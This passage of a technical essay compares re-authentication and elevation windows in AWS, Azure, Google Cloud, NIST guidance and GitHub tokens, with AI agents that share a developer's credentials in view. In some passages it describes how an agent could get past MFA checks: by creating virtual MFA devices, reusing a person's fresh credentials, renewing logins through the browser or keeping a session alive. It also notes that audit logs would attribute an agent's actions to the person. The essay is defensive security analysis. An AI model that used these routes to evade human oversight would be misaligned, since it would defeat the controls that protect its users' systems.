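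A tag can replace the present key but probably not the age key. The provider could write the login time into the tag, but AWS's date and numeric operators compare a key only with a fixed value in the policy, so they can't subtract the login time from the current time. The `aws:TokenIssueTime` key records when AWS issued the temporary credentials, and AWS suggests that a program could update the date in a policy that uses this key every day to force people to get new credentials. That works for a daily limit but would be awkward for a thirty-minute one, and a recent issue time doesn't show that a person authenticated recently.

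The newer `aws login` command lets a developer sign in through the browser and use the resulting temporary credentials in the terminal. AWS's entries for the MFA keys mention GetSessionToken, AssumeRole and the console as sources of temporary credentials, but not this command, so it is unclear whether its credentials keep the browser login's MFA status. If they do, signing in to the console with MFA could also give the terminal, and an agent working there, access to the production bucket. If they don't, the strict Deny statements would block requests made with them. A customer who relies on MFA conditions should test this with a harmless request before staff start using the command.

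### An agent with the administrator's credentials

AWS expected software to make the requests. It describes a user typing a code into an application, which receives credentials with MFA status and then calls the API on the user's behalf. In the example with Sofía, the caller may be "an application that she is running". The design depends on the application doing what she wants, as a simple script usually does. That is less certain with an agent, because it chooses its own requests as it runs.

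Suppose the storage administrator enters a code at 10:00 to replace one file in the production bucket. An agent using the same credentials in the same terminal is clearing out old test files. At 10:20 it mistakes a production folder for a test folder and deletes it. The MFA age is 1,200 seconds, which is under the policy's thirty-minute limit, so the Deny doesn't apply and the deletion goes ahead. The policy would have blocked the same deletion at 9:50, before the administrator entered the code.

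This is inherited elevation again, because the age key measures the time since a person supplied a code, and any process holding the credentials passes the test. The call to GetSessionToken contains the device's identifier and the code. It contains nothing about the file that the administrator meant to replace, so AWS has no record of that intention to compare with the agent's request. (S3's separate MFA Delete feature and AWS's keys for marking agent traffic work on other principles.)

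The policy still limits the damage better than GitHub's window does. The agent can't extend the thirty minutes by working through them, and the customer can apply the age test only to the few resources that matter most. If the administrator enters three codes at least thirty minutes apart during an eight-hour day, the production bucket is open for 90 of 480 minutes, or about 19% of the day. The limit protects less if the agent retries failed requests, because a deletion that AWS refuses at 9:50 and 9:55 could succeed at 10:01 if the agent picks up the administrator's new credentials.

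AWS ties the elevation to a particular set of credentials, so an administrator can elevate without also elevating the agent, which a shared browser profile doesn't allow. GetSessionToken returns new credentials and leaves the old ones unchanged. If the administrator uses the new ones in one terminal window and the agent keeps the old ones in another, AWS will refuse the agent's requests to the production bucket. This works only if the agent can't read the new credentials, which is harder to ensure if a tool has saved them on the same laptop.

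MFA conditions work best against an agent that has only a copied long-term access key. A strict Deny blocks its requests at 10:20 and at any other time, whatever the person has been doing. This is a substantial advantage over GitHub's sudo mode, which doesn't protect against copied tokens.

The agent might respond to the refusal by asking its user for a code. If the user pastes one into the chat, the agent can submit it and get credentials that pass every MFA test until they expire or exceed a policy's limit on MFA age. AWS can't distinguish this from the user typing the code herself. The user has at least made a decision, but it covers everything the new credentials can do, not just the request that failed.

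An agent that holds a user's access key may also be able to meet an MFA condition without the user, if it has permission to create virtual MFA devices, which generate codes in software. AWS warns that anyone in a trusted account with this permission can produce an MFA claim that satisfies a role's trust policy. Its support article exempts creating and activating MFA devices from the MFA requirement, presumably so that new staff can set up their first device. AWS advises letting only specific, trusted identities manage MFA devices, which seems more important now that agents are in use.

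Audit logs don't establish who acted. If an IAM user signs in with MFA and then assumes a role, CloudTrail, AWS's log of account activity, records `mfaAuthenticated: true` for actions under that role, even though policies can't test the role's credentials for MFA. If Richard assumes a role at 10:00 and an agent uses it at 10:55, the log entry for the agent's action shows that Richard authenticated. An investigator could easily take this as evidence that he was present at 10:55.

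AWS warns that the recommended Deny can break any code or scripts that use access keys. A nightly backup, for example, runs with nobody there to enter an MFA code. The customer then has to exempt the backup, perhaps by giving it a role without an MFA condition. If the developer's own login can assume that role, an agent using the developer's credentials can too, without an MFA code.

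## MFA conditions in Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud

AWS lets each customer decide which API calls need a recent MFA login, while Microsoft requires MFA for most changes to Azure resources. Google Cloud requires a second factor in its web console but largely lets customers decide whether to require one in the terminal. Microsoft and Google also let customers limit the age of a login, but they mostly check it when an application asks for a token, whereas AWS can check it on every request.

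### Mandatory MFA on Azure

Microsoft introduced its MFA requirement for Azure in two phases. In October 2024, it began requiring MFA for everything people do on the Azure portal website, including viewing a resource. Phase 2 began on 1 October 2025 and covers the Azure command-line tool (CLI), Azure PowerShell, the mobile app, direct API calls, and tools such as Terraform, which create cloud resources from a written description. With these, people need MFA to create, update or delete a resource, but not to read one.

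Azure Resource Manager, the service that receives these requests, makes the check, so switching tools doesn't avoid it. Customers could postpone the second phase until 1 July 2026 at the latest, so it should now apply almost everywhere. An organisation's most senior administrators can still ask Microsoft to lift it temporarily.

No customer can permanently opt out of Microsoft's MFA requirement, which covers test environments, student accounts and the emergency accounts organisations keep in case of lockouts. It also overrides exceptions in customers' own MFA policies. People who sign in through an outside identity provider can comply if the provider confirms to Microsoft that they used MFA. AWS's condition keys don't recognise MFA reported this way.

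The main exemption from Azure's MFA requirement is for managed identities and service principals, which are accounts for software. A script that signs in with a person's account has to meet the requirement, and Microsoft advises customers to move such scripts to a software account. The requirement also doesn't apply to Azure's separate clouds for the US government and certain countries.

The rule applies only to requests sent to Resource Manager's address. Deleting a storage account goes through that address, but deleting a file inside one normally goes directly to the storage service, so mandatory MFA shouldn't affect it. The mistaken folder deletion in the AWS example would probably not trigger the check on Azure. The rule generally doesn't cover Microsoft Graph, the API for managing user accounts and other company data, either.

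### One delete request, step by step

Suppose a developer has signed in to the Azure CLI with only a password and tries to delete a server.

1. The CLI sends the request with an access token. The token contains claims, which are statements from Microsoft's login service, Entra, about the user and the login. No claim records MFA.
2. Resource Manager refuses the request. It returns an error and a claims challenge, which tells the client what kind of login the token lacks.
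3. A client that supports the challenge uses it to ask the developer for a second factor. According to Microsoft, other clients show only the error, so the developer has to work out that signing in again would help. It recommends version 2.76 or later of the CLI for the best results.
4. After the developer passes MFA, Entra issues a new token that records it. The client can then repeat the request, and Resource Manager accepts it.

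This is more helpful than AWS's plain access-denied message. But Microsoft gives no maximum age for the MFA in the new token, so the rule resembles AWS's check of whether MFA was used, not its check of how long ago.

Many developers will never see the challenge, because Microsoft advises organisations to require MFA at sign-in, before anyone runs into the error. Customers can also test the requirement in advance with Azure Policy, which sets rules for resources. Microsoft's *Azure mandatory multifactor authentication* describes ready-made rules that block changes by users who haven't used MFA, and customers can introduce them for one region or resource type at a time. These rules check whether MFA took place, but not when.

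### Limiting the age of a Microsoft login

Customers who want to limit the age of an MFA check can use Conditional Access, Entra's tool for writing login rules. Its sign-in frequency setting controls how long users can go before signing in again. The default is a rolling window of 90 days, according to Tenable's *Ensure sign-in frequency for Intune Enrollment is set to 'Every time'*. An MFA prompt answered on 1 October could therefore still satisfy the MFA requirement for a deletion in December, unless the organisation has set a shorter limit.

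Even with a one-hour limit, a user can go much longer between sign-in prompts. In an example from Microsoft, a user signs in to a Windows computer at midnight, locks it at 00:30 and unlocks it at 04:45. The next prompt arrives at 05:45, five hours and 45 minutes after the sign-in, because unlocking the computer refreshed the stored login and restarted the one-hour limit. Similarly, someone who unlocks a laptop after lunch could give an agent another hour of access without meaning to.

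Even under the strictest setting, "every time", Entra can prompt for a new login only when an application sends the user back for a new token. Microsoft notes that the setting works best with resources that can detect when a client needs a new token, and that these resources send the user back only once the session expires. A program with a valid token may therefore make many requests, including deletions, between prompts.

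Entra also has a grace period, described in Microsoft's *Configure adaptive session lifetime policies*. It doesn't prompt a user who completed MFA in the last five minutes, even if a different policy now requires re-authentication. Microsoft does this to allow for clock differences and to avoid prompting users too often. If a developer passes MFA at 10:00 to open a payroll system, an agent using the same login could reach another protected application at 10:04 without a prompt. The window is short, but an agent can do a lot in that time.

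### Protecting one operation or one role

Conditional Access policies usually apply to a whole application. For more precise control, an administrator can create a label called an authentication context and attach a policy to it. An application can then require that label before a particular operation. Protected actions use these labels for changes to Entra itself, such as editing the Conditional Access policies. If an administrator's current login doesn't satisfy the label's policy, Entra prompts for a stronger or newer one.

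With protected actions in Microsoft Entra, a customer could let administrators read settings all day with an ordinary login but require a security key and a fresh sign-in to weaken the company's login rules. This is closer to GitHub's sudo mode than mandatory MFA is, because an ordinary login isn't enough to make the change. Protected actions cover Entra settings but not Azure resources, so they don't protect servers from deletion.

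In Azure, customers can use Privileged Identity Management to limit how long someone holds a powerful role. An administrator is normally only eligible for the role and has to activate it for a limited period before using it. O365Reports' *Conditional Access Now Supports Reauthentication on Sensitive Apps & High-Risk Actions* (2024) explains that an "every time" policy can require fresh proof of identity at activation. Without that check, an agent that shares the administrator's login might be able to activate the role itself.

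Activation gives the role to the account, so any session signed in to that account should be able to use it until it expires. A separate browser profile or a second terminal window with its own credentials wouldn't keep the role from an agent, although the first can work for GitHub's sudo mode and the second works on AWS. Temporary roles are therefore worse than GitHub's sudo mode or AWS credentials at separating a person from an agent, but they are very good at limiting what either can do when the role isn't active.

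### Google's checks in the console

Google Cloud is phasing in a requirement for "2-step verification", its term for MFA, in its web console. An August 2025 version of the documentation also applied the requirement to gcloud, Google Cloud's command-line tool. The current version exempts gcloud, although people who have turned on 2-step verification still need their second factor to sign in to it.

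Google's rule is also easier to avoid than Microsoft's. It takes effect on or after 20 October 2026 for established organisations whose staff sign in with Google passwords, and those organisations can delay it by 90 days or opt out. Google has not announced a date for accounts that use an outside identity provider.

Google separately asks people to re-authenticate before what it calls sensitive actions. Google Cloud's *Reauthentication* defines these as changes to billing assignments and changes to who has access to an organisation, folder or project. A user has to enter a password or complete MFA if all three of these conditions hold:

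- The user starts the action in the web console.
- The user has not re-authenticated in the last 15 minutes.
- Google manages the user's account.

Google says re-authentication is meant to stop attackers who have stolen a privileged user's cookie, and 15 minutes suits that purpose much better than GitHub's two hours. This window is also an overall timeout, so a browser agent could change a project's access rules ten minutes after its user re-authenticated but would trigger a prompt after twenty.

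The terminal has no equivalent prompt. In an email to customers, Google Cloud (2025) named eleven API calls that correspond to the sensitive actions, but added that the check would not initially apply to programs making those calls with a user's account. The current documentation still limits the check to the web console. An agent can therefore use gcloud to give a stranger access to a project without being prompted, while a person making the same change in the web console is prompted.

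Service accounts, Google's accounts for software, are exempt, and so are people who sign in through Workforce Identity Federation, which connects an outside identity provider. Deleting a server or a storage bucket isn't on the list of sensitive actions, so the list would protect better against an intruder taking control of a project than against an agent destroying something by mistake.

### How long a gcloud login lasts

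Google's main control over the terminal is session length. Google Cloud's *Configure session controls for reauthentication* explains that a customer can set a separate limit of one to 24 hours for each application. In one example, users must touch a security key every hour to keep using Google's command-line tools, and sign in again every four hours to keep using the web console. Setting the shorter limit for the terminal would be reasonable if agents work there.

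A customer attaches these limits to a group of users through an access binding. A binding can also require an access level, a set of conditions such as using a company-owned laptop or a certain network. According to Google Cloud, bindings restrict a user's ability to get an access token, which gcloud and Terraform need. The check therefore applies to all later requests made with the token, and a customer can't require a more recent login just for the production bucket.

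According to Google Cloud's *Apply policies to user groups using access bindings*, a customer can require users to re-authenticate with a normal login, a password or a security key. If the customer chooses a password and an outside provider manages the passwords, Google sends users to that provider, and those still signed in there pass without typing anything. An agent that can operate the browser as well as the terminal might therefore renew the login with nobody at the computer. A security key that needs a touch avoids this.

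Google Cloud sessions used to never expire for customers who hadn't set a limit. Google Cloud announced a 16-hour default for these customers and introduced it for some organisations in June 2026. A developer who signs in at 9:00 would then keep access until 1:00 the next morning, so an agent sharing the session could still work through the whole evening.

Customers can also exempt applications. Google Workspace's *Set session length for Google Cloud services* gives the example of a program that runs on a server with a person's credentials when nobody is there to sign in. Google's guide to session controls suggests longer sessions for some applications, including the console and command-line tools, "to preserve the large context window required for optimal performance". A context window is normally the amount of text a language model can take into account at once, so Google may be thinking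 of AI tools, though it doesn't name them. A longer session would be convenient for those tools, but it would also give an agent more time to act on an old login.

### What an IAM condition can test

Google's access policies, like AWS's, can include conditions on individual requests, but those conditions can't test how recently someone used MFA. Google Cloud's *Attribute reference for IAM Conditions* lists the attributes a condition can use, such as the resource name, the time of the request and the requested URL. None of them gives the time of the user's last login.

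Access levels are the closest Google Cloud comes to an MFA condition. Google Cloud's *Custom access level specification* includes tests for whether the user signed in with MFA and which kind of second factor they used, but not how long ago they did so. Conditions can refer to access levels only for Identity-Aware Proxy, which controls access to web applications and connections to servers. Google Cloud's *Configuring a credential strength policy* limits the MFA test to that proxy and Google Workspace, so the test couldn't protect a request to delete a storage bucket.

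The MFA test also depends on the latest sign-in. If someone has marked a laptop as trusted, Google may skip the second factor when they sign out and back in. It then records the new login as password-only, and a policy that requires MFA blocks it. Google suggests that customers who always need a strong login consider turning off trusted devices.

Conditions can still make access temporary. To let a colleague manage a project until noon on a particular day, an administrator could add this to the grant:

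`request.time < timestamp("2026-10-07T12:00:00Z")`

Google would refuse the colleague's requests after that time, regardless of when they logged in. Privileged Access Manager automates such grants. According to Tutorials Dojo, people can use it to request temporary access to a resource, and customers can require a written justification and someone's approval. The approver reviews the request before anyone knows exactly what an agent in the same account will do with the access. Google Cloud's *Overview of IAM Conditions* says customers can add conditions to these temporary grants too, so an approver could limit one to a single bucket.

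### An agent that uses the command line

Suppose an agent runs the Azure CLI or gcloud under a developer's login. At 9:50 the agent tries to delete a production server that it has mistaken for a test server. At 10:00 the developer passes MFA to do something in the terminal. At 10:20 the agent tries to delete a second production server, having made the same mistake.

On Azure, the result at 9:50 depends on how the developer signed in that morning. If they used only a password, Azure refuses the deletion. The CLI might then ask for a second factor, which would give a developer who hadn't just tried to change anything a reason to check what the agent was doing. If they answer the prompt without checking, the agent can repeat the deletion with the new token. If they signed in with MFA at 9:00, as Microsoft recommends, the deletion succeeds immediately. At 10:20, the deletion succeeds in either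 case.

A sign-in frequency of one hour wouldn't change the result at 10:20, since the login is only 20 minutes old, but it would eventually stop an agent that the developer had left alone. Privileged Identity Management would block the deletion at 9:50, because an account without an active role can't delete the server, even if the agent has a valid token. Once the developer activates the role at 10:00, the agent has it too.

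On Google Cloud, the agent would normally delete both servers, because Google requires no MFA for gcloud and doesn't treat deleting a server as a sensitive action. With a one-hour session and a security key, a login at 9:30 would cover both deletions, since both fall within the hour. The agent would lose access at 10:30 unless the developer touched the key again. Over an eight-hour day, the developer would have to touch the key about eight times, and each touch would give the agent another hour of access to everything the account can do.

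Google Cloud warns that tools such as gcloud store tokens on disk without encryption, so giving the agent a different login on the same laptop may not separate its access from the user's.

Google's conditions on resources would prevent the mistaken deletions more reliably than either company's login checks. An administrator could limit the developer's everyday permission to servers whose names begin with "test-". The agent's attempts at 9:50 and 10:20 would then fail, regardless of when anyone last used MFA. A condition can also restrict which roles a user may grant, and it applies in gcloud, where the re-authentication prompt doesn't. Google also has conditions for agents, including one that checks whether an agent is using a read-only tool. That condition applies to tools reached through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI systems to other software, so it doesn't cover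 an agent that runs gcloud commands.

The table compares the controls in the three clouds. For AWS it assumes a strict Deny based on the age of MFA.

| Control | Where the check happens | Can a policy set a maximum age? | Who is exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure: mandatory MFA | Each request to create, update or delete a resource | No, it tests only whether the user passed MFA | Managed identities and service principals |
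| Azure: sign-in frequency | When an application needs a new token | Yes, but with "every time" there is a five-minute grace period | Anyone the customer leaves out of the policy |
| Google Cloud: session length | When an application needs a new token | Yes, from 1 to 24 hours | Users and applications the customer leaves out |
| Google Cloud: sensitive actions | At the action, in the web console only | No, Google fixes it at 15 minutes | Service accounts, Workforce Identity Federation users and anyone using gcloud |
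| Google Cloud: IAM conditions | Each request | No, they can test the date and time but not the age of a login | Not applicable, since they can't test for recent MFA |
| AWS: MFA condition keys | Each request | Yes, in seconds | Nobody automatically, but the rule refuses assumed roles and federated users unless the customer exempts them |

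## How long an elevation window should last

One authentication unlocks sensitive actions for 15 minutes in Google Cloud's console, two hours on GitHub and as long as 36 hours with AWS credentials. Some security specialists favor shorter limits because they leave an intruder less time. Others argue that frequent prompts stop few intruders and train people to answer without thinking. Both sides are mostly discussing ordinary login sessions, which usually last much longer than elevation windows, and neither says much about agents.

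### The case for short limits

Someone who steals a session cookie can use it until the service stops accepting it. WorkOS, which sells login software, made this point after researchers used publicly available AI models to find flaws in Zoom and build a working attack in under 24 hours. A company that uses Zoom can decide how long a stolen session stays valid, but it can't control how quickly Zoom fixes its software.

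An older web-security handbook in O'Reilly's online library lists the limits OWASP suggested at the time, which were two to five minutes for high-value applications and 15 to 30 minutes for low-risk ones. According to the handbook, the right length depends on the application, but every application should have some limit.

GCVE's *CWE 613*, a copy of an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, notes that a short limit doesn't help if a thief uses a stolen token immediately, although it does stop the thief from using the token repeatedly. A 15-minute limit would not stop a thief who copies a cookie at 10:00 and deletes a project at 10:01, but it would stop someone who buys the cookie the next day.

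The type of limit matters as much as its length. cur.at's *Short session expiration does not help security* examines the common advice to end a session after 15 minutes of inactivity. A thief can keep such a session alive by sending requests, so an overall timeout is needed to cut them off. An older OWASP page gives 20 minutes of inactivity and eight hours overall as example limits, but notes that most web frameworks (ready-made code for building sites) supported the first type and few supported the second. Version 5.0 of MITRE's catalogue has a separate entry for timeouts that are too long.

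### NIST's limits, level by level

NIST sets figures for both kinds of timeout in *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton et al., 2025), which replaced the 2017 revision of its authentication rules in July 2025. The rules are for US federal agencies, but other organisations can follow them voluntarily.

NIST's *Authentication Assurance Levels* defines three levels of login. Level 1 allows a password alone. Level 2 requires two factors, and federal agencies must use at least this level to make personal information available online. Level 3 also requires a cryptographic key that can't be copied off its device.

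In these rules, "shall" marks a strict requirement, and "should" marks a preferred course that an organisation may depart from. NIST changed several of its limits from one to the other.

| Level | Overall timeout, 2017 | Overall timeout, 2025 | Inactivity timeout, 2017 | Inactivity timeout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 days (should) | 30 days (should) | None | Optional |
| 2 | 12 hours (shall) | 24 hours (should) | 30 minutes (shall) | 1 hour (should) |
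| 3 | 12 hours (shall) | 12 hours (shall) | 15 minutes (shall) | 15 minutes (should) |

The biggest change is at level 2. NIST's 2017 rules required agencies to log people out after 12 hours, or after 30 minutes of inactivity. Agencies must still set a definite overall timeout, but NIST now only recommends limits of 24 hours overall and one hour of inactivity. An agency could choose 48 hours, but it would have to document the choice in its security plan. NIST's change log doesn't include a reason for the longer limits.

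Cloudaware's *IA-11 Re-authentication (L)(M)(H)* still gives the old figures. It reproduces guidance from FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, in which 12 hours and 30 minutes are both limits that providers cannot exceed.

These figures limit how long a person can stay signed in, not how long a sudo-style window lasts. The closest NIST provision is step-up authentication, in which someone already signed in authenticates again to raise the session to a higher level. NIST also allows a service to treat a session as weaker than the login that opened it, so the service could lower the session again after five minutes or leave it raised until it ends. If a raised session followed the level 3 rules, it could last 12 hours. NIST's rules therefore allow GitHub's two-hour window but don't specifically support it.

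### Activity, tokens and workarounds

When an agent shares the session, NIST's rules on activity cause more trouble than its timeout lengths. NIST defines an inactivity timeout as ending a session after a period without activity "from the subscriber", and its glossary defines a subscriber as an individual, so an agent's clicks shouldn't count. But the same rules require session activity to reset the timeout, and the service can't tell whether the activity came from the subscriber or the agent.

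Suppose a developer signs in at 9:00 and goes to lunch at 12:00. With a one-hour inactivity timeout, the session ends at 13:00. If an agent keeps working in the session, it stays open until the overall timeout, which at level 2 could be 9:00 the next morning. The agent therefore also weakens the protection against someone who sits down at the computer while the developer is away.

According to NIST's older commentary, only interaction with a session resets its timer, and using a different application doesn't. This limits the problem slightly, because an agent with its own login would not keep the developer's session open.

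Warnings before a timeout might not help either. Temoshok and colleagues advise services to ask for activity shortly before an inactivity timeout, for example two minutes before, so that people don't lose their work. But a browser agent could click "Stay signed in" as easily as a person could.

NIST doesn't accept an access token alone as a sign that the user is present, so API calls made with one presumably shouldn't reset the session timeout. That would stop a coding agent in the terminal from keeping the session open with its token, but a browser agent doing the same job would reset the timeout because it sends the session cookie.

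NIST prefers sessions to constant authentication because repeated requests for credentials are inconvenient and encourage workarounds, such as caching an activation factor like the PIN that unlocks a security key. The software can then supply the PIN itself, and the service records a recent authentication even though the person may have done nothing.

An agent makes this workaround more tempting. A developer who is tired of entering codes could give the agent the password and access to the program that generates the codes. The agent could then open a new window whenever the old one closed, and a five-minute window would protect less than a two-hour window that only the developer could open. Temoshok and colleagues note that NIST's assurance levels are meant to protect against stolen credentials, not against people who share theirs willingly.

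NIST's longer limits for device-bound sessions have a similar weakness, because they give an agent on the same device more time.

### The case against frequent logins

Some security specialists think frequent logins make people less safe. Pennarun (2025) makes this argument in *Frequent reauth doesn't make you more secure*, written for Tailscale, which sells private networking software.

Pennarun argues that most attackers are far away and steal passwords by phishing, so administrators should assume that an attacker already has the password and rely on the second factor. Asking for both more often strengthens neither and gives attackers more chances to steal credentials. Frequent MFA requests also make a fraudulent one harder to notice.

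A thief who steals a laptop usually finds the screen locked. Pennarun argues that the lock already does what a login prompt would do, without interrupting anyone still at the keyboard. He accepts a 15-minute session for something as valuable as a bank account, but he thinks the common 7- or 30-day limits are too long to stop a hijacker and still annoy everyone else.

Some administrators also require frequent logins so that access changes take effect. Certain company login systems send an application the user's role only at sign-in, so a person who has changed jobs or left could keep their old access until the next login. Pennarun would send these changes in the background and cut off a lost device at once. If a service needs to confirm that someone is at the keyboard, he recommends checking right before the sensitive action.

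The argument is sensible, but Pennarun offers no measurements for it, and Tailscale sells products that make these checks. The company doesn't entirely follow his advice either. Its *Key expiry* lists a session of 30 days, one of the lengths he dismisses, for its own administrators' website.

Microsoft, which has many more users, reaches a similar conclusion. It warns that people who enter their credentials out of habit may enter them into a fake prompt. By default, its login service doesn't ask again unless something has changed, such as the password or whether the device meets company rules. It also advises customers to limit how many applications require a new login every time. In its guide to login settings, Microsoft says its research shows that its recommended settings suit most organisations, but it gives no figures.

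Microsoft's 90-day default is a kind of inactivity timeout. According to the same guide, Office programs require a new login after a password reset or more than 90 days of inactivity. An agent that used the account once a week could presumably keep the login active indefinitely. Customers can also let people skip MFA for one to 365 days in a browser they have used before.

Several of Pennarun's alternatives, most clearly screen locks, work poorly when an agent shares the session. In one of Microsoft's examples, a company requires a new login every hour. A user signs in at midnight, starts uploading a document in the browser, and locks the computer at 00:10 while the upload continues. The user unlocks the computer at 02:45, finds the upload complete, and only then gets a login prompt. This is convenient for an upload, but an agent could also keep working behind a locked screen. For background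 work, Microsoft postpones the login check until the user next interacts with the browser, and its guidance doesn't address whether an agent's click would count as user interaction.

Checks that run in the background have the same limitation. They might confirm that the laptop meets company rules and that its owner still works for the company, but both remain true when an agent deletes the wrong project.

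Re-authenticating users right before a sensitive action is much more useful than making them log in often, and sudo mode does this when no window is open. Pennarun's argument against frequent logins therefore doesn't justify long elevation windows. A company could accept this argument, keep its staff signed in for months, and still close the window five minutes after each sensitive action.

### What an agent can do before the window closes

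An agent that makes one API call every five seconds would make 60 calls in a five-minute window, 180 in a 15-minute window and 1,440 in a two-hour window. A person who changes one setting a minute would make 5, 15 or 120 changes in the same periods.

Most of an agent's calls will probably be harmless, such as reading a list of files. If one call in 5,000 is a damaging mistake, and mistakes occur independently, the chance of at least one in *n* calls is 1 − (1 − 1/5,000)^*n*. At 12 calls a minute, that is about 1.2% in five minutes, 3.5% in 15 minutes and 25% in two hours. The mistake rate is invented, so only the comparison between windows matters. Real mistakes tend to come in groups, because an agent that has confused two projects may act on the wrong one several times.

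A shorter window helps less against prompt injection. An attacker who plants instructions on a page may need only one call, and the agent can make it within five seconds of reading the page. A shorter window still lowers the chance that the agent reads the page while the session is elevated.

An agent that makes a call every five seconds will never trigger an inactivity timeout that any call resets, even one of two minutes. Under a 15-minute inactivity timeout, it can make 17,280 calls in a day. An overall timeout of 15 minutes, which activity does not extend, stops it after 180 calls. GitHub's timeout is somewhere between the two, since an agent that only reads ordinary pages would not restart it.

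A shorter window can reduce the time a session stays elevated without adding prompts. Someone who takes three sensitive actions a day, each more than two hours after the last, sees three prompts whether the window lasts five minutes or two hours. The five-minute window elevates the session for 15 minutes a day, enough time for an agent to make 180 calls at one every five seconds. The two-hour window elevates it for six hours, enough time for 4,320 calls.

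Shorter windows burden people who do a lot of sensitive work at once. A manager who spends 20 minutes inviting colleagues would see one prompt with a two-hour window, two with a fixed 15-minute window, and four with a fixed five-minute window. An administrator doing such work for eight hours would see 4, 32 or 96 prompts. Pennarun's and Microsoft's warnings apply to this person, who may well start to approve everything. A shorter window doesn't reduce the agent's opportunities here either. If the administrator answers each prompt immediately, the session stays elevated all day, and the agent has time for 5,760 calls with any of the three windows.

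### Lengths in practice

Services that protect similar actions choose very different windows. Fedora's *sudo timeout* gives five minutes as the default for Unix sudo. Geocodio, a small service for working with addresses, keeps sudo mode open for 60 minutes but lets users leave it early, which GitHub does not.

Recommendations for whole logins also vary. The Australian Signals Directorate, a government security agency, publishes model settings for Microsoft's login service, and one of them, *SESSION*, has administrators sign in again every four hours. Cisco's *Network Authentication for Zero Trust Access* suggests signing in again about once a day for most applications and as often as hourly for sensitive ones.

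| Gate or rule | Type | Length | Calls at one every five seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unix sudo, default | Elevation window | 5 minutes | 60 |
| Google Cloud, sensitive actions | Elevation window | 15 minutes | 180 |
| Redmine sudo mode | Elevation window | At least 15 minutes | 180 |
| AWS, sample production-bucket policy | Elevation window | 30 minutes | 360 |
| Geocodio sudo mode | Elevation window | 60 minutes | 720 |
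| GitHub sudo mode | Elevation window | 2 hours | 1,440 |
| GitLab Admin Mode | Elevation window | 6 hours | 4,320 |
| AWS GetSessionToken, default | Elevation window | 12 hours | 8,640 |
| Cisco, sensitive applications | Login | 1 hour | 720 |
| ASD, administrators | Login | 4 hours | 2,880 |
| NIST, level 3 | Login | 12 hours | 8,640 |
| Google Cloud, default session | Login | 16 hours | 11,520 |
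| NIST, level 2 | Login | 24 hours | 17,280 |
| Tailscale, administrators' website | Login | 30 days | 518,400 |
| Microsoft Entra, default | Login | 90 days | 1,555,200 |

The last column is not a maximum for GitHub, Redmine or Microsoft, because activity can extend those periods.

For a service whose users run agents, a window that ends 15 minutes after authentication seems a reasonable starting point, with a button to end it early. Occasional users would hardly notice the difference between 15 minutes and two hours. The few people who do sensitive work all day might need something else, such as a separate administrator login that they don't share with an agent.

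A fixed 15-minute limit would block the mistaken 10:20 deletion, but a deletion at 10:04 would succeed under every elevation window in the table.

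## The case for credentials that work without a person: tokens and API keys

A re-authentication window of any length needs a person to open it, but much of the work that developers automate runs when nobody is around. A company may rebuild and test its software at 3:00 every night, put a new version online whenever a change is ready, and run a script each hour to copy data between two services. If a service required a password or a touch on a security key during the nightly build, the build would fail.

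These jobs use a token or an API key instead, a string that the service accepts without further proof. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* describes how this has always worked at Railway, a software hosting company: a program authenticates and calls an operation, and the operation runs. Defenders of this design say safety should come from limits set in advance, with each credential reaching only what its job needs and expiring soon.

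### Why a prompt wouldn't help a nightly build

Requiring a second factor from an unattended job adds little security. The script would need access to the secret that generates the codes, which would probably be stored next to the token, so a thief who copied one would copy both. It seems more honest to accept that no person is present and focus on what the credential is allowed to do.

A token can also have far fewer permissions than a person's login, such as read access to a single repository (a project's stored code and its history). Suppose the developer in the earlier timeline gives the agent its own token, which can only change one project's code. The agent's attempts to delete the webhooks then fail at both 9:50 and 10:20, because typing a password in the browser doesn't change the token's permissions. No elevation window offers this protection, but it depends on the agent having no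 access to other credentials.

Short life and narrow scope protect against different things. If a token leaks at a random point in its life, the thief has on average half of that life left, which is about six months for a one-year token, 45 days for a 90-day token and four hours for an eight-hour token. A short life therefore matters a great deal for forgotten tokens. As with elevation windows, it does little against an agent's mistake or a thief who acts at once, and narrow scope is the main protection in those cases.

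### GitHub's tokens

GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* describes two types of personal access token. The older, "classic" type uses broad scopes and can reach every repository its owner can reach, except in organisations that have blocked such tokens.

GitHub (2022) introduced fine-grained tokens as a replacement. Each token can access the resources of only one user or organisation, and its creator can limit it to chosen repositories and set separate permissions for areas such as code, webhooks and members. An organisation can also require an administrator to approve each new token, which can read only public material until then. GitHub automatically approves tokens created by the organisation's owners, even though they have the most power.

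Applications get OAuth tokens when a user authorises them in a browser. OAuth tokens use scopes like those of classic tokens, and GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps* defines the `repo` scope as full access to public and private repositories. GitHub Apps, a newer kind of integration, get tokens that can do only what both the app and the user are allowed to do. According to GitHub's *Refreshing user access tokens*, these tokens last eight hours and come with a refresh token that the app can exchange for a new one within six months.

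| Token | What it can reach | How long it lasts | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic personal access token | Every repository the user can reach, within broad scopes | No required expiry | The user, though an organisation can block the type |
| Fine-grained personal access token | One owner's resources, with chosen repositories and permissions | 30 days by default, 366 days or no expiry if policy allows | The user, plus an administrator if the organisation requires it |
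| OAuth token | Whatever its scopes cover | Until someone revokes it or it goes unused for a year | The user, in a browser |
| GitHub App user token | What both the app and the user may do | 8 hours, renewable with a refresh token | The user, who authorises the app |

GitHub revokes personal and OAuth tokens that nobody has used for a year, and any valid token that someone publishes in a public repository, according to GitHub's *Token expiration and revocation*. An agent that uses its token once a month avoids revocation under the first rule. The eight-hour limit stops a thief who copied only the access token, but a program that also has the refresh token can keep renewing its access for months with nobody present.

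Developers can't yet use fine-grained tokens, the safer type, to work across several organisations at once, use GitHub's package storage, or contribute to public projects where they aren't a member. GitHub describes these gaps as temporary. For now, a developer who needs to do any of these things has to create a classic token, and may well leave it where an agent can read it.

Default expiry limits are also loose. A fine-grained token can last forever unless an organisation or enterprise sets a maximum. GitHub's *Setting a personal access token policy for your organization* gives organisations a default maximum of 366 days, which is too long to count as short-lived, and no expiry requirement for classic tokens.

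### One prompt when someone creates the token

GitHub protects the creation of personal access tokens with sudo mode, so a developer has to prove their identity to create one. Later API requests that use the token don't trigger a prompt, because sudo mode applies to the browser session.

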